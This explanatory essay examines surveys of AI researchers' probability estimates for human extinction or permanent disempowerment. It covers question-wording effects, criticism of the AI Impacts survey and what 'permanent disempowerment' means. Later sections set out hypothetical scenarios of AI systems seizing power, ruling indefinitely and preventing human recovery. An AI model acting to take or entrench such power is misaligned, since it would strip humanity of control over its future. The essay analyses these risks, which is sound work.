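In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts wrote three versions of the question and randomly assigned one to each respondent.

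| What would cause the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the question about control was twice as high as the median for the general question. It should be no higher, because any catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. The same thing happened in 2022, when the medians were 10% for the control question and 5% for the general one, in much smaller groups.

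Each respondent saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Luck is not a good explanation for the difference between the two random groups. Their means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time. The medians probably exaggerate the difference, because people like round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

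A more likely explanation is that the narrower version gives respondents a route to disaster, "inability to control", which they would have to think of themselves if asked only about "future AI advances". Psychologists have long known that people often judge a detailed scenario more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Grace and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct, and describe the answers as mostly consistent.

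All three versions of the AI Impacts question include the word "permanent", so the survey can't isolate its effect. Logically, removing the word should leave the answers the same or raise them, because the question would then also cover disasters that humanity recovers from. But respondents gave a higher answer to the narrower version about control than to the broader one, so logic can't reliably predict how they would react.

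Another question in the survey omits the word "permanent". AI Impacts asked nearly all respondents to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible effects on humanity. "Extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is lower than all three in the table, even though this question has no permanence condition. The difference shouldn't be attributed to the missing word, because the format is different and the question concerns effects "in the long run", which already suggests something lasting.

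A clean test would randomly assign people to questions that differed only in the duration they specified, such as "permanent", "lasting at least a century" or none. No published survey seems to have done this. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when Katja Grace, who leads the project, defended its methods in 2025.

### Criticism of the survey, and Grace's reply

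News stories in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to how AI Impacts had framed the survey questions behind that figure.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the survey questions and declined to take part. He objected that they were written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom, and that some told respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform humans at everything. That assumption appears in the question about good and bad outcomes but not in the three about extinction and disempowerment, so this part of his objection doesn't affect their medians. Tim van Erven, who answered the survey and later regretted it, complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.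 The puzzle about control gives his complaint some support, because a version of the question that named a mechanism got noticeably different answers.

Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face questioned the survey's sample. AI Impacts had left out AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to respond than junior ones who were keen to be heard.

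Grace's reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, deals mainly with this last kind of worry. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, but the invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that the headline number was not produced by people already strongly worried about AI, although it does not show that the number is right.

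Grace also answers the suggestion that people who write "5%" mean a tiny probability. In a separate study, respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, gave extinction estimates almost a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%.

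AI Impacts chose a wording broader than extinction because it wanted to include any outcome that would effectively be the end of humanity. It concedes that, as a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% or 10% is literal extinction, and Grace sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and AI researchers often express more concern about those, so summaries that mention only extinction can mislead. It is also unclear how respondents treated recovery, because they could have counted every collapse of civilization, only those with no hope of recovery, or none.

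In a newer survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risks. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys of probabilities hide the uncertainty and diversity normal in science. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier one, since a person can see a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Grace notes that the newer survey's response rate was 4%, so its sample may also be less representative.

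### What people who work on the risk mean by disempowerment

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees, and 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk agreed to have their answers published. Their median probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

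The specialists' 25% and the AI researchers' 5% come from different questions, so they do not show that the specialists are five times as worried. The organisers' question did not mention AI, so nuclear war counted too. It also left out the phrase "similarly … severe", with which AI Impacts had limited disempowerment to outcomes about as bad as extinction. Some of the gap is surely real, though, since people who rate a danger highly are more likely to work on it.

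The comments show how differently people read the word:

- One respondent would not call a future disempowered if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- Another meant a future in which humanity has lost control and few or none of its values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to successors who keep many of those values.
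- Someone who put extinction below 10% saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but did not think the future would necessarily be bad as a result.
- One found the term hard to define, because most people have limited control over how they spend their time even now.

Two of these people could both expect AI systems to run the world indefinitely, in ways that most humans would approve of, and still disagree about whether this is permanent disempowerment. One might say it is because humans are no longer in charge, while the other might say it isn't because human values still shape the future. Their answers could differ by tens of percentage points, even though they agree about AI and about whether humans will return to power. Whether such a future is bad is also at issue in Carlsmith's final premise, which he kept separate from disempowerment itself.

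The respondent who found the term hard to define also thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. They attributed most of the risk to the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war linked to a collapse of civilization. For someone with that view, the answer depends heavily on what happens to the survivors.

### Whether survivors would rebuild

Civilizational recovery is the rebuilding of a complex, technologically capable society by the survivors of a collapse. No global collapse has happened, so the evidence comes from smaller disasters and from how civilization first arose.

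The history of disease is fairly encouraging. According to *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), the great bubonic plagues killed between 25% and 50% of people in the regions they struck, and civilization there faltered but recovered. The influenza of 1918 infected about a third of the world's population and killed between 3% and 6%. These cases show that societies can survive enormous losses without collapsing, but they are much weaker evidence about rebuilding after a collapse, because enough institutions survived each time to keep society functioning.

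#### Survivors

Recovery depends first on whether anyone survives. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered disasters of increasing severity, up to one that kills 99.99% of people and leaves about 800,000 alive. Rodriguez thought even this was fairly unlikely to lead directly to extinction, partly because stored food and other supplies would give survivors time to learn to produce their own.

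Survival would not guarantee recovery, however. If 800,000 people were scattered over every continent, most would live in small groups, and few groups would include both a doctor and someone who could smelt metal. Ord attributes much of humanity's success to cooperation in large numbers and across generations, and notes that the largest foraging communities had perhaps hundreds of members. A million people in one fertile region might rebuild much faster than a larger population scattered in groups that could not reach each other.

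#### Knowledge

Survivors of a collapse would begin rebuilding with domesticated crops, tools, books and the knowledge that electricity and vaccines are possible. Agriculture also arose independently in several parts of the world, including the Middle East, east Asia, New Guinea and the Americas, which suggests that civilization did not depend on a single lucky invention.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Ord dates our species to about 200,000 years ago and farming to about 10,000 years ago, so people lived without agriculture for roughly 95% of human history. Farming also began independently in places where the climate and local species were suitable, and a disaster that ruined the climate would remove that condition. Second, knowledge can disappear. Ord observes that if each generation had to learn everything anew, people could not make even a crude iron shovel. Much of what people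 know today is stored on computers that survivors could not switch on.

#### Resources

The first industrial societies relied on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned much of it. William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* is broadly optimistic about recovery but treats this as a serious concern and a further reason to leave some coal in the ground. However, survivors would find huge quantities of refined metal in abandoned cities and could get some energy from charcoal and water power. A shortage of coal seems more likely to delay a second industrial revolution than to prevent it, but no society has industrialised on a large scale without coal.

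The longer recovery takes, the more time there is for a natural disaster to end humanity. If recovery takes 10,000 years, and disasters such as asteroid impacts have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity in any century, the delay adds an extinction risk of about 1%. The danger is much greater if there are few survivors, because a local drought or epidemic could kill them all.

#### Values

A rebuilt society might have advanced technology and still be a terrible place to live. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, so people who rebuilt civilization might not abolish it again. Survivors might inherit moral ideas along with technical ones, but scarcity and warlords could make abolition less likely.

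This uncertainty affects existential catastrophe and disempowerment differently. Bostrom's later definition refers to humanity's potential for *desirable* development, so a permanent slave empire would be an existential catastrophe even if humans ran it with great technical skill. It would not disempower the human species, at least in the sense of humanity losing the power to shape its future, because humans would be in charge. A forecaster who expects survivors to rebuild but doubts their values should therefore assign a higher probability to existential catastrophe than to permanent disempowerment.

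### When AI systems still hold power

Most of this evidence concerns survivors whose recovery nobody is trying to prevent, but an AI system that has taken power might try to prevent it. The history of the Americas is a better guide to that situation than the history of Europe after the plague. *Existential risk and future of humanity* roughly estimates that disease, war and occupation following the Europeans' arrival may together have killed as many as 10% of the world's people, though the causes are very hard to separate. Plague survivors in Europe inherited the land, while survivors in the Americas faced conquerors who stayed, and many peoples never regained control of their territory. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes on a local scale, the annihilation of a people and permanent enslavement, are similar.

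The reasons for optimism about recovery after a collapse mostly do not apply under AI rule. Eight billion people could survive with every library intact and still be unable to act. After a collapse, population can regrow and people can relearn lost skills over time, whereas AI rule could become more entrenched and harder to end with each decade.

Human dictatorships are a more relevant comparison, and nearly all of them have ended. But dictators die, depend on soldiers who can refuse orders, and face rival states. A worldwide AI regime might have none of these weaknesses. It could have others, such as a hidden fault or a conflict between AI systems, so it might still fall. But being 95% confident that survivors would rebuild after a nuclear war does not justify being 95% confident that people would overthrow AI rulers.

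The end of AI rule would not guarantee recovery either. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a human regime that lasts for thousands of years and ends only when a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone.

Optimism about recovering from civilizational collapse applies best to loss of control over AI when the AI fails along with civilization. This is plausible for a system that still needs people to run power stations and make computer chips, since the collapse would destroy its own support. In an intermediate case, dormant copies of the AI might survive on old machines, leaving people able to rebuild farms and cities but afraid to rebuild computer networks. They would govern themselves and could live decently, but without an entire branch of technology. Whether this counts as recovery depends on how much power humanity must regain.

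### One view of AI, two answers

Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance of each of three separate outcomes this century:

- 1% for human extinction caused by AI;
- 3% for AI systems taking power and ruling for good;
- 4% for AI systems causing civilization to collapse and then failing, which leaves survivors free to rebuild if they can.

They disagree only about the survivors. If *r* is the chance that survivors rebuild, and "permanent" means "never reversed", the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

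1% + 3% + 4% × (1 − *r*).

A forecaster who expects recovery 95% of the time answers 4.2%, while one who expects it 50% of the time answers 6%, which is over 40% higher. A reader who saw only the two totals would probably assume that the forecasters disagreed about AI.

The gap changes if "permanent" means "very unlikely to be reversed". With a 90% threshold, a collapse counts in full if the chance of recovery is below 10%, and otherwise doesn't count at all.

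| Chance that survivors rebuild | Answer if "permanent" means never reversed | Answer if it means at least 90% likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.2% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% | 4% |
| 5% | 7.8% | 8% |

On the second reading, the two forecasters give the same answer, although they disagree about recovery. A third person, who is very pessimistic about survivors, gives twice their figure. Some respondents might answer 4% simply because they think "disempowerment" means losing power *to* someone or something, and so leave out a collapse after which nobody rules.

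A forecaster could also apply optimism about recovery too widely. Suppose the 3% were the chance that AI systems take power at all, and the forecaster assumed that people would reverse 95% of takeovers, the same share as for collapses. The total would then be 1% + 0.15% + 0.2% = 1.35%, less than a third of 4.2%. The whole difference comes from assuming that rule by AI is as easy to recover from as a natural disaster.

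People who rebuilt civilization might eventually build dangerous AI again. If they faced the same risks each time, the optimist's total over all rounds would rise from 4.2% to about 4.4%, and the other forecaster's from 6% to about 6.1%. The increases are small because a collapse followed by recovery is unlikely. They would be much larger if advanced AI usually ended in collapse.

Views on recovery can affect an answer more when more of the risk comes from collapse. In this example, they can move the total from 4% to 8% at most. If the forecasters had agreed on 1% for extinction, 1% for lasting AI rule and 6% for collapse, the optimist would answer 2.3% and the other forecaster 5%, more than twice as much. Views on recovery make no difference for someone who thinks AI would either kill everyone or rule forever.

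In the surveys too, views on recovery can change an answer by at most the probability of a collapse. To explain the whole gap between the median of 5% among AI researchers and 25% among the summit's respondents, people would have to see at least a 20% chance of a collapse in which the only open question was whether survivors would rebuild, and few of the published comments suggest that they do. Different expectations about AI, the broader question and the choice of respondents probably explain most of the gap. Neither survey asked about recovery separately, so how much views on it contribute is unknown.
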